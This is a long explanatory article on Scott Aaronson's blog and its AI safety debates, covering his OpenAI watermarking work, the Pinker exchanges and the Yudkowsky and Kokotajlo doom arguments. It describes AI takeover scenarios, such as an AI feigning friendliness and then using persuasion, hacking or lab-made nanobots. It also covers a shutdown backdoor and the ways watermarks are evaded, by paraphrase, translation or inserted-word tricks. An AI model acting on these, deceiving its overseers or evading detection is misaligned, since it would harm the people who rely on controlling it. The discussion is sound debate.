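# Shtetl-Optimized: Scott Aaronson's blog and its debates on AI safety

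## What is Shtetl-Optimized, and how did it come to debate AI safety?

Shtetl-Optimized is the personal blog of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He started it in October 2005, and by May 2025 it had more than a thousand posts (Aaronson, 2025, *Cracking the Top Fifty!*). Its main subjects are quantum computing, which uses quantum mechanics to calculate, and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Aaronson also often writes about politics and philosophy and, since 2022, AI safety. A shtetl was a Jewish village in Eastern Europe before the Holocaust. Aaronson told the journalist John Horgan in 2016 that the traits that make him seem odd today, such as obsessive reading and literal-mindedness, would have suited him to life in one (*Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big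 Question I Throw at Him*, Scientific American).

Aaronson keeps a warning under the blog's title, quoted in his interview with The Texas Orator (2024): quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel." A quantum computer can hold a vast number of candidate answers in superposition (a weighted combination), but, as Aaronson explained to Horgan, a measurement returns just one of them at random, which is no better than guessing. Any speed-up has to come from amplitudes, the numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to each possibility. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so a well-designed algorithm can make the paths to wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to arrange this only for special problems, such as factoring large numbers. Aaronson has spent many posts rebutting claims that ignore this limit, and for years he was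 similarly reserved about predictions of superhuman AI.

The blog's readership extends well beyond specialists. In *New comment policy* (July 2024), Aaronson counted himself among people with audiences of thousands or more, and Mike Randolph, a long-time reader, commented that much of the technical content was over his head. People who work on AI risk joined the discussions early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI could destroy humanity, was arguing in the comments by 2008.

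A few terms recur in the AI debates. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can write essays or answer questions by making these predictions repeatedly. Most of the 2022 arguments were about GPT-3, a language model made by the company OpenAI. Scaling means improving language models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The usual example of failure, which Aaronson repeated to Horgan, is a vastly intelligent machine that converts the universe into paperclips because somebody programmed it with the wrong goal.

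### Aaronson's doubts before 2022

Aaronson set out his early view in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by about 2045 people would be able to upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson agreed that no known law of physics forbids this. But he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

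His main reason came from complexity theory, where researchers are used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. Aaronson thought the question "How can we build a human-level AI?" called for the same approach. He added that very distant goals often turn out to be the wrong ones, that enough smart people were already thinking about this one, and that programming soccer-playing robots at Cornell had taught him little about intelligence. He also gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, according to which human history may well be short, because a typical human is unlikely to live at the very start of a long one.

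Yudkowsky replied in the fourth comment that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was far off. He added that five years before the first heavier-than-air flight, such flight still looked fifty years away or impossible. This is a good objection to a guess of centuries, but a weaker one to Aaronson's main reason, which concerned what a researcher could usefully do in 2008 and would hold whether AI was thirty or three hundred years off. They also disagreed about what was missing. Yudkowsky wrote of "AI's key," but Aaronson, when recommending Yudkowsky's writings to a correspondent, said he doubted that AI had a single key.

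In 2016 Aaronson told Horgan that he supported a few people spending their lives on AI safety, and he defended Yudkowsky against those who dismissed him for lacking a high-school diploma. But the danger was probably not among his top ten worries. He argued that people master things by trying, failing and trying again, whereas superhuman AI was supposed to allow only one attempt. Safety work might even backfire if it hastened the arrival of powerful AI or lulled people into thinking the problem was in hand. Aaronson said he was sceptical about problems where he had "neither rigorous math nor empirical data" to show him his mistakes, so either one could weaken his objection.

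### From a comment thread to OpenAI

Aaronson judged that both had arrived by 2022. Several commenters, including Max Ra and Matt Putz, asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he meant it.

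On 17 June 2022, Aaronson announced in the post *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave to study the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI. He would work mostly from Texas and keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum computing centre. The job ended up lasting until August 2024. He credited his former student Paul Christiano with laying the groundwork for a mathematical theory of alignment. He gave even more credit to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which he had not expected and which finally let researchers test their intuitions.

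The announcement drew two complaints on social media, and Aaronson answered both the next day. Some people complained that he had waited until AI safety was respectable, and he admitted that he had. He said he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the scientific mainstream, so the right time to join a fringe subject is when one can see its path into that mainstream. He conceded that this reasoning might be self-serving. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted his name more than his findings. He wrote that he could not prove them wrong and that people would have to judge by the work. He had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, so readers could expect his general thoughts about safety but nothing proprietary.

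### The exchanges with Steven Pinker

Ten days later the blog hosted a debate about whether there was anything to be afraid of. It grew out of a quarrel between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Alexander had argued in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* that the blunders critics found in one model would mostly disappear in the next. Marcus disagreed in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, saying that researchers had already given scaling a very well-funded trial and that the failures of the resulting systems counted as evidence against it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker discussed this by email with Aaronson and others, and wrote an essay that Aaronson (2022) published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

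Pinker thought the evidence showed that people don't use language the way GPT-3 does. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, which he reckoned was equal to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. He also thought the question of whether scaling would lead to "artificial general intelligence" was badly posed. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. (A remark collected in New Savanna's *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) traces nearly the same wording to AI pioneer John McCarthy.) For example, a clever strategy for winning a basketball game would be stupid if the team wanted to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than one all-purpose superintelligence.

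Aaronson conceded that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. If the mind is a computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. With sped-up copies of other great minds as well, people would soon have little intellectual work left beyond understanding the results. Aaronson did not expect engineers to build AI this way. He used the example only to show that something would plainly count as superintelligence, which makes whether anyone can build it an engineering question.

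Aaronson had used a version of this example before. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he imagined a human mind running at ten thousand times normal speed and played superintelligence down by arguing that people could still follow such a mind, in extreme slow motion. In 2022 he used a slower version of the same mind as proof that superintelligence made sense. His estimate of what speed alone would do to the world had changed a good deal.

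Pinker objected that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to world politics, and that a thousandfold speed-up barely helps when the space of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson replied in the comments that the second objection changes the subject, because the thought experiment speeds up a mind that already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space. Aaronson seems right about this. Pinker had a stronger point that laboratories and particle accelerators would still run at normal speed, though Aaronson had allowed for this by imagining an AI Einstein who waits an excruciatingly long time for results. How much the wait matters depends on how often science lacks data rather than ideas. Mateus Araújo, a commenter, claimed that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years earlier.

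Pinker and Aaronson also disagreed about an AI's goals. Pinker mocked the notion that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson answered that it would not need one to be dangerous, since humans have driven at least 900 animal species extinct, mostly because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them. Another commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, argued that even a pure altruist has a reason to seek power, because almost any goal is easier to reach for someone who controls the surroundings. Pinker thought the real hazards were things like unemployment and deception, each needing its own remedy. Aaronson replied that even narrow AIs, if they beat the best humans at every well-defined task, would leave people living in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by machines.

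A second round followed on 21 July. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do similarly well or badly across many mental tests, and asked why it could not extend well beyond the human range. Aaronson (2022) built *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* around Pinker's reply that *g* only measures differences among humans. Pinker compared it to a consumer magazine's overall score for cars, from which an engineer can learn nothing about how engines work. He also compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", saying that anyone could recognise Superman but no one will ever meet him.

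Aaronson took this as a retreat, because if people could recognise superintelligence on sight, the idea was coherent and only its physical possibility remained in dispute. They were partly disagreeing about the word "coherent", which Pinker used to mean physically realisable. But Aaronson also made a substantive argument that the human brain is unlikely to be near the limit of what physics allows, since the width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited its size, and evolution never optimised it for algebraic number theory. He ended by asking whether Pinker thought machines that do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or thought they might come this century but would still be mere tools. Pinker's superpower analogy does not answer that question.

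### How the comment section works

Much of this argument took place in the comments, which appear in one numbered list where people answer each other by name and number. For most of the blog's life, nearly anyone could comment. Aaronson tried to answer everyone, including hostile commenters, except raving antisemites and people enraged that he had dismissed their proofs about P versus NP, the central open problem of complexity theory.

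In July 2022 one or more trolls exploited that openness for a week, posting personal abuse and impersonating real academics so well that close colleagues believed the comments were genuine. Aaronson, who had just been hired partly to think about the misuse of language models, wrote that he had begun to doubt the authenticity of almost any text. He responded in *A low-tech solution* by setting up the Shtetl-Optimized Committee of Guardians, made up of volunteers whom he knew personally or by reputation, or who had an honourable record on the blog. He would email them any comment that made him uneasy, and he promised to follow their verdict if it was clear.

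The trouble continued despite the committee. Aaronson wrote that by 2024, commenters using new pseudonyms were asking polite questions under every post, then becoming abusive once he engaged. On 15 July 2024 he announced that he would treat all comments as private letters to him. He would publish and answer a selection, in consultation with the committee, much as a newspaper prints letters to the editor. The policy was still in force in February 2026 (Aaronson, 2026).

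Most of the 60 published responses to the announcement expressed relief on his behalf. Several readers said they had always skimmed the threads for his answers and now expected better ones. A commenter called tau regretted the loss of "a particularly poignant town square". Another, AG, had valued Aaronson's exchanges with civil critics of Israel and hoped he would keep arguing with civil opponents.

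Comment counts are a poor measure of how discussion changed after July 2024, when Aaronson began choosing which comments to publish. *OpenAI!* drew 222 comments and the first Pinker debate drew 302 when comments were open, while *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, posted after the change, has 31. But that post thanked a funder and invited applications, which gave readers less to argue about, and *The Singularity Is Far* has only 113 despite years of open comments. The count of 31 also leaves out any comments Aaronson chose not to publish. The more serious problem for anyone following the AI debates is that when an objection is missing from a thread after July 2024, readers can't tell whether nobody raised it or Aaronson left it out.

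## What did Aaronson work on at OpenAI, and how does the watermark function?

Aaronson's one-year leave at OpenAI grew to two years. In 2023 he described the terms to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. OpenAI paid his salary so he didn't have to teach, and he only had to visit San Francisco every month or two. He was a contractor and held no shares. His non-disclosure agreement left him free to criticise the company. In the comments under *Openness on OpenAI* (2024), he wrote that, as far as he knew, he was under no non-disparagement agreement.

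Aaronson began by asking what complexity theory could contribute to AI safety. OpenAI's staff already had an answer in mind, a theorem from 1990 called IP = PSPACE. It shows that a weak computer can learn the answer to any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory by cleverly questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy computer. Aaronson's example was a superintelligent alien who could prove to us, in a short conversation, that White can always win at chess. OpenAI hoped for something similar with a human asking the questions and an AI answering them.

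Aaronson never developed this beyond an analogy. The proof works by turning the logical steps of a computation into polynomials, which is possible only because "White can always win" has an exact mathematical meaning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an AI being good to people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him for one on their weekly calls, but Aaronson had no progress to report. He also hoped to help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but progress came mostly from trial and error, which OpenAI's engineers were better at. He told Filan that he did better once he looked for a problem "more annoying than existential".

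Aaronson described several projects in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. One was a cryptographic off switch, a secret input that would shut a model down. The model might be unable to find and remove it without solving a very hard mathematical problem. Another was Minesweeper learning, named after the computer game, a theory of how to learn when a wrong guess can kill the learner. His slides for a May 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, added the question of why a system that has only seen green emeralds should expect them to stay green rather than turn blue in 2030.

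Watermarking got the furthest of Aaronson's projects at OpenAI. A watermark here is a hidden statistical signal in AI-written text that someone with a secret key can detect. Aaronson had the idea in the summer of 2022, partly because trolls were impersonating people on his blog. He noticed that cheating students, propagandists and impersonators all need to hide the AI's part in their writing. OpenAI could instead have logged everything its models wrote and let people search the log, but a clever person might have used the searches to learn what other customers had been doing. It could also have trained a classifier, a program that learns to tell human text from AI text. But classifiers sometimes attributed parts of the Bible to a machine, and Aaronson expected any given classifier to become less accurate as models wrote more like people.

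### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, *p*, and the server normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the server draws the token, not the model itself.

The watermark replaces true randomness with a keyed pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The function takes the last few tokens plus one candidate for the next token, and returns a number *r* between 0 and 1. The system then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that candidate. The OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which used runs of five tokens (four earlier ones and the candidate).

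For example, suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |

The second token wins, even though the first had a higher probability. The exponent makes it harder for unlikely tokens to win. The third token would have needed an *r* above about 0.93 to beat the second.

To anyone without the key, every *r* looks like a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. With such numbers, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. For any *x* between 0 and 1, the first token's value is below *x* when its *r* is below x^0.5, which has a chance of x^0.5. For the other two tokens, the chances are x^0.3 and x^0.2. The probability density of the first token's value at *x* is the derivative of x^0.5, which is 0.5 × x^(−0.5). At that value, the first token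 wins if the other two values are below *x*, which has a chance of x^0.3 × x^0.2, or x^0.5. Multiplying the density by this chance gives 0.5 for every *x*, so integrating from 0 to 1 also gives 0.5, the first token's original probability. The powers of *x* always cancel because the candidates' probabilities add up to 1.

Aaronson told Filan that this surprised some people, who had expected a watermark to lower the quality of the text. But the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token, so a user who enters the same prompt twice tends to get the same text. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random draws, which weakens the signal but restores some variety.

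The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it can recompute every *r* but can't work out the *p* values. For each token it calculates ln(1/(1−r)), which is large when *r* is close to 1, and adds up the results. The winning token in the example, with an *r* of 0.9, scores 2.3. In ordinary text the *r* values are spread evenly, so the average score is 1 per token. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*, so the average is higher.

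How much higher the score is depends on how much choice the model had. If every step offered two equally likely tokens, the system would pick the one with the larger *r*, and the average score per token would be 1.5. A watermarked text of 400 tokens would then score about 600, while ordinary texts of that length would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. A detector that flagged everything above 500 would wrongly flag about two ordinary texts in a million, and would miss watermarked ones about as rarely.

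Predictable text carries almost no watermark signal. After "The ball rolls down the", the model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent, and the next token in a list of prime numbers is even more predictable. If every step offered one token at 99 per cent and another at 1 per cent, the average score per token would be only about 1.05. A 400-token text would then score about 419, well within the normal range for ordinary text. The text would need about 43,000 tokens to stand out as clearly as in the first illustration.

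Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with 1/δ² × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of the model's uncertainty) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length needed, but going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. He said in the lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

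### What defeats it

Changing one word spoils every run of five tokens that contains it. If someone replaced every tenth token in the 400-token illustration, half of the runs would survive and the expected score would drop from 600 to 500, which is still five standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. Shorter runs would survive editing better, but with runs of a single token, the system would always favour the same words, and people might notice.

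Aaronson had no defence against rewriting the whole text, for example by having another model paraphrase it, or by asking for an essay in French and running it through Google Translate. His 2023 slides included another attack, in which the user asks for an essay with "pineapple" inserted between each word and the next, then deletes the pineapples. The watermark is also a wrapper around the model, so anyone who can run the model on their own computer can leave it off. Aaronson didn't know how to build it into the model's parameters.

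OpenAI would also have to decide whether to publish the key. Publishing it would let anyone check a text for the watermark, but also let them keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared, or forge it on something OpenAI's models never wrote. If OpenAI kept the key secret, the police would have to trust the company about whether ChatGPT had helped a terrorist write a letter, which was Filan's example. A scheme in which one key inserts the watermark and a different, public key checks for it would solve this. Aaronson called that an interesting open problem.

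### Why OpenAI held it back

In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he hoped OpenAI would introduce the watermark with future GPT releases. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working detector but hadn't released it. General public opinion doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a passage from the article quoted by Willison (2024).

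After the article appeared, OpenAI added an explanation to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method "highly accurate" and effective even against local changes such as paraphrasing, but "trivial" for bad actors to get around by translating the text or rewording it with another model. (When Aaronson discussed paraphrase, he meant having another AI rewrite the whole text.) OpenAI also worried that detection could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid because English isn't their first language. It had prioritised marking images, audio and video, which it considered riskier. It also pointed out that even a low rate of false alarms adds up. At one in 10,000, a service that checked ten million human-written essays would wrongly flag a thousand.

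These are real problems, but Aaronson had already named the main one, circumvention, in 2022, and a watermark could still catch a student who hands in ChatGPT's text unchanged. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, which it left out of its explanation. In May 2024 Aaronson wrote in a comment that people feared watermarking would put any company that used it at a competitive disadvantage, and that for OpenAI it was "only a commercial risk". It isn't clear from the outside how much this mattered.

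### Text watermarks since 2024

Google has put its SynthID watermark into its Gemini models and released the text version as open-source software (InfoQ, 2026). For other companies, the push came from the European Union. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine (DLA Piper, 2026). The accompanying code of practice covers text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to the new rules (Information Age).

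Anthropic chose a version of SynthID for its new Claude models and said, in a notice quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that the marks would apply worldwide. The blogger John Gruber called this "a perversion of writing" and returned to the subject in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). ArentFox Schiff objected that a watermarked model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the algorithm favours it. This can happen on any single draw, but under a scheme like Aaronson's it happens no more often than with ordinary random sampling.

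OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still described the technology as early, with "significant limitations". OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT text only in the EU, but business customers anywhere could turn the watermark on.

The new scheme descends from Aaronson's. Its detector adds up scores of the same form, and the scheme also leaves each token's overall probability unchanged, but it keeps some randomness after the key is fixed. Xiang Li, lead author on OpenAI's technical report, explained this to Fan Xiaoli (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to call today's weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30 per cent, so the average stays at 50 per cent. With any one key, both words can still come up.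 OpenAI limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use.

The results Fan reported are much weaker than the illustration of 400 evenly balanced choices. With a target of 1 per cent false alarms, the detector caught about 95 per cent of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80 per cent of 200-token ones. Swapping 10 per cent of the words for synonyms cut detection of 400-token texts from 92 to 66 per cent, and swapping 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent. OpenAI warned that the watermark can't show how much of a text a person wrote, although Aaronson had hoped in 2022 that a detector could, in principle, pick out which parts of a long text came from GPT. For now only approved researchers and institutions can use OpenAI's detector.

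Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how much editing the two schemes can survive in theory. They assumed a text of *n* tokens in which a fraction n^(−a) still carries the watermark after editing, and a model whose uncertainty (one minus the probability of the most likely token) is about n^(−b). For very long texts, a good enough detector can find Aaronson's watermark if 2a + b is less than 1. Detecting textGrain in its basic form requires 2a + 2b to be less than 1, and no detector can work above that threshold.

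In a text of 10,000 tokens of which a tenth still carry the watermark, Aaronson's scheme would need an uncertainty of roughly 1 per cent for detection, and textGrain would need roughly 10 per cent. The theory ignores constant factors, so these numbers are only a guide. Aaronson's own detector, which simply adds up the scores, works no further than textGrain's limit, so his scheme has this advantage only with a more sophisticated detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't, so more varied output need not make a watermark harder to detect.

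### Verdicts on the two years

Aaronson wrote *Openness on OpenAI* in May 2024, a few months before he left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had recruited him, had just resigned, and OpenAI was breaking up their Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Aaronson was a member of the team. He wrote that avoiding AI safety for 15 years now seemed "a huge mistake", and that he would spend his remaining months trying to get watermarking deployed. He had told Filan that he could work on the watermark for another five or ten years and still not fully solve the problem. He defended his colleagues as smart and serious about their mission, and said he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who believed the talk about safety.

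Several commenters thought this proved little. Seth Finkelstein and John Schilling argued that nobody would have let Aaronson into such a room. Finkelstein added that good people can do bad things when the incentives are wrong. Aaronson replied that he had only reported what he saw, and he agreed that critics were most persuasive when they granted that the staff meant well but argued that good intentions might not be enough. Another commenter, hnau, wrote that tech companies often keep a team or project going just to placate senior technical people, that engineers call this a "science project", and that Aaronson himself might be OpenAI's. The launch of textGrain, which builds on his scheme, is evidence against hnau's suggestion, though it came more than two years later and under legal pressure.

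A commenter called Devdatt asked how watermarking would reduce the chance of AI destroying humanity. Aaronson answered that it had "nothing to do with preventing doom", except as a test of whether AI companies could coordinate on a popular safety measure that might cost any one of them business. He said even Yudkowsky supported watermarking for this reason, and admitted the project had never been a great fit for the Superalignment team.

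By that test, the companies' record is mixed. Google was already using a text watermark, but Anthropic and OpenAI adopted theirs only when EU law required it, and OpenAI launched its watermark in ChatGPT only where the law applied.

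## Why did Aaronson reject Yudkowsky's case for doom, and what did critics reply?

Yudkowsky's case starts from how companies make AI. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, a 2023 podcast discussion that Aaronson transcribed for the blog, Yudkowsky said that modern AIs are "grown more than built". Training produces enormous tables of numbers that nobody can read, so engineers can't reliably choose the finished system's goals. But companies keep making AI more capable, and he saw no obvious obstacle that would stop them before it was smarter than humanity.

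Two more claims lead from there to extinction, and Yudkowsky listed both when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say what he denied. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a brilliant AI won't automatically be kind. The other is instrumental convergence. An AI doesn't have to hate people to kill them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Yudkowsky added in the podcast that people also take up space, use resources and might build a rival AI.

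### Orthodox and Reform

Aaronson agreed that AI could end in catastrophe, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would happen and how fast. In a November 2022 post called *Reform AI Alignment*, he joked that if AI alignment was a religion, as critics often said, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch alongside the Orthodox one, as Judaism does. He placed Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, in the Orthodox branch, and himself in the Reform branch, along with a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. The post listed eight points on which the branches differed.

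Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the Orthodox side, answered all eight points in the comments. He called four of Aaronson's descriptions "unfair mischaracterizations" and argued that the Orthodox were right on the other four. Aaronson thought the corrections were mostly quibbles. As they argued, much of the disagreement turned out to be about time.

Aaronson had written that the Orthodox worry most about FOOM, a very fast jump from harmless-looking AI to AI that can overpower humanity, perhaps within hours or days. He expected a "slow-moving trainwreck" more like climate change, which informed people see coming decades ahead but can't agree to stop. Kokotajlo objected that even Yudkowsky often spoke of periods like six months. Aaronson then suggested that a jump of a year or less should count as FOOM and one of a decade or more should not, and said he firmly expected a decade or more. Kokotajlo,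 who had built models of the process, was fairly confident it would take less than a decade and thought it could easily take less than a year.

Aaronson and Kokotajlo differed in a similar way about misuse. Aaronson worried at least as much about people using AI as a weapon as about an AI with plans of its own. He guessed that AI could help bad people destroy the world decades before it could do so without them. Kokotajlo put the gap at about a year. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that people would use AI to destroy the world during that year, and thought the danger from misaligned AI was a lot higher.

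Kokotajlo wrote that if superhuman AI were a century away, the Reform position would be right "pretty much across the board". He asked when Aaronson expected it. Aaronson didn't answer in the thread, but he had already said that AI's limited connections to the physical world would severely restrict it for at least the next century. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted the limits of machines in 2022.

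### How far intelligence gets you

That prediction rested on another of the eight points, the limits of pure intelligence. Aaronson wrote that for 15 years he had read comments in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI emailing instructions to a laboratory, which unwittingly makes self-reproducing nanobots that let the AI take over the world. He expected enormous bottlenecks at the last step. A hostile AI would need a stable power supply, good ways of acting on the physical world and probably human allies. It would also have to rely mainly on dangers people already know about, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons.

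This was part of Aaronson's reason for treating AI as one of several connected dangers. For example, an invasion of Taiwan might change which country gets the chips needed to train AI. Kokotajlo thought the other dangers were small by comparison, and that the outcome would depend on how well about a thousand engineers did their jobs. Aaronson's point about known dangers is a stronger reason to prepare for pandemics and nuclear war, but an AI that used them would be no less deadly.

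Kokotajlo expected a clever AI to get power and allies fairly easily, by pretending to be nice and then using persuasion or hacking. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, made a better objection, which holds even if AI develops as slowly as Aaronson expected. People would gradually put AI in charge of everything because it was better and cheaper, and would patch over any accidents. By the end, AI would control the machinery that people need to survive. Aaronson's bottlenecks would offer little protection in this case, because the AI wouldn't have to seize anything.

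Aaronson asked why winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, don't rule the world. Kosoy and Aspden replied that intelligence, in this debate, means the ability to achieve one's goals, including through charm and political skill. Aaronson answered that companies and governments are full of people who take orders from less intelligent bosses. He thought the people who rise are good at convincing others that they share their values. Kosoy pointed out that convincing people is also a mental skill, so an AI that could do everything people can would have the boss's skills as well as the mathematician's. Kosoy added that a paperclip-making AI would kill people only because the plan that produced the most paperclips required it, not because it resented taking orders.

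A commenter called Ilio noticed that Aaronson had been on nearly the opposite side when he debated Pinker that summer. Aaronson called this "the curse of the moderate". He had to stress to Pinker's supporters that superhuman AI was conceivable and would have enormous effects, and to Yudkowsky's supporters that it wouldn't lead almost automatically to FOOM.

### Research, the public and pivotal acts

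Aaronson saw research on existing systems as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work. Kokotajlo asked how studying DALL-E's failures could show anyone how to align an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Aaronson's best example came from Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which found that even when a language model has been trained to give false answers, researchers can look inside it and recover something like its internal representation of the truth. Kokotajlo found this exciting but thought the training methods of 2022 would fail on models smarter than people.

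Yudkowsky made the same complaint in the podcast, that researchers were approaching a big problem with small solutions that wouldn't scale. Aaronson answered that scientists have made progress for centuries by solving the small problems they can, but he conceded that there might not be enough time for that now.

Aaronson also wanted safety research to convince mainstream scientists. He compared the scientific literature to a blockchain, the shared record behind Bitcoin, because anyone can try to add a block but nobody can start a separate chain and keep the authority of the main one. Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science's support but thought it changed too slowly. He thought good research could start outside universities and move into them later.

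Aaronson and Kokotajlo came closer to agreeing on the need for public support. Aaronson had written that the Orthodox thought most people would have to be saved from AI despite themselves, while he felt an almost absolute duty to win broad public support. Kokotajlo asked whether he would stick to this even if it doomed the world. Aaronson said he wouldn't, but that before acting behind the public's back he would remind himself about 500 times that human judgement is unreliable. Kokotajlo replied that in that case he and Yudkowsky were Reform too. He also asked, fairly, since Aaronson claimed to be on the public's side without having consulted it, whether Aaronson had sought public approval for his watermark, or OpenAI for GPT-3.

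A pivotal act is a drastic step meant to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI. An early, mild example was to copy safety researchers' minds into computers so that they could think faster. Aaronson's later example was to use an aligned AI to impose worldwide surveillance, and he feared that such an act could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox shared this fear but believed that without a pivotal act, somebody would eventually build the misaligned AI. He pointed out that governments already look for secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Kokotajlo wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", partly because it gave people an excuse to build powerful AI themselves. Aaronson also found it unhelpful, because nobody knew what a useful pivotal act would be.

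Some readers objected to the labels. Connor Flexman, who leaned towards Reform on many of the points, accused Aaronson of setting two group identities against each other and of making the Orthodox sound elitist and overconfident. Others thought the labels would encourage tribal thinking. The labels also fitted individuals badly. Ilio went through the list and sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. The labels caught on anyway, and Quanta Magazine soon repeated them in an article on aligning AI with human values.

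### The bully and the nerd

By March 2023, friends who feared AI kept asking Aaronson why he wasn't more frightened. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* began with his emotional answer. He restated the case for doom in terms a medieval peasant could follow: an alien may soon become far smarter than us, its friendliness so far proves nothing, and unless we can control it completely, we should destroy it before it destroys us. To Aaronson this sounded like the way school bullies see nerds and, at worst, the way antisemites see Jews. He had always opposed such attitudes and didn't want to adopt one towards a being that hadn't harmed anyone. He wrote that if it came to a war, he didn't yet know which side he would be on.

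The analogy explains Aaronson's feelings, and he claimed little more for it. He expected that Yudkowsky could list at least 30 differences between the two cases. But the analogy doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Bullies are wrong about nerds because nerds aren't plotting to kill them, and Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagreed about whether a future AI would plot to kill people.

The analogy also treats the AI as if it already existed. The commenter dankane argued that declining to build an AI because you don't know how it will turn out is more like deciding not to have children than like bullying a child. Aaronson accepted that preventing nerds from existing was less bad than killing them, though he thought both were bad. Later in the thread he agreed that every person and company should have the right not to create a superintelligence. After that concession, he could use the analogy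 to argue against little except mistreating an AI that had already been built.

### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

Aaronson's other argument was about orthogonality. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one takes you no distance in the direction of the other. Aaronson instead proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that intelligence and good goals are largely but not completely independent. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thought this was a "nontrivial achievement", because it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

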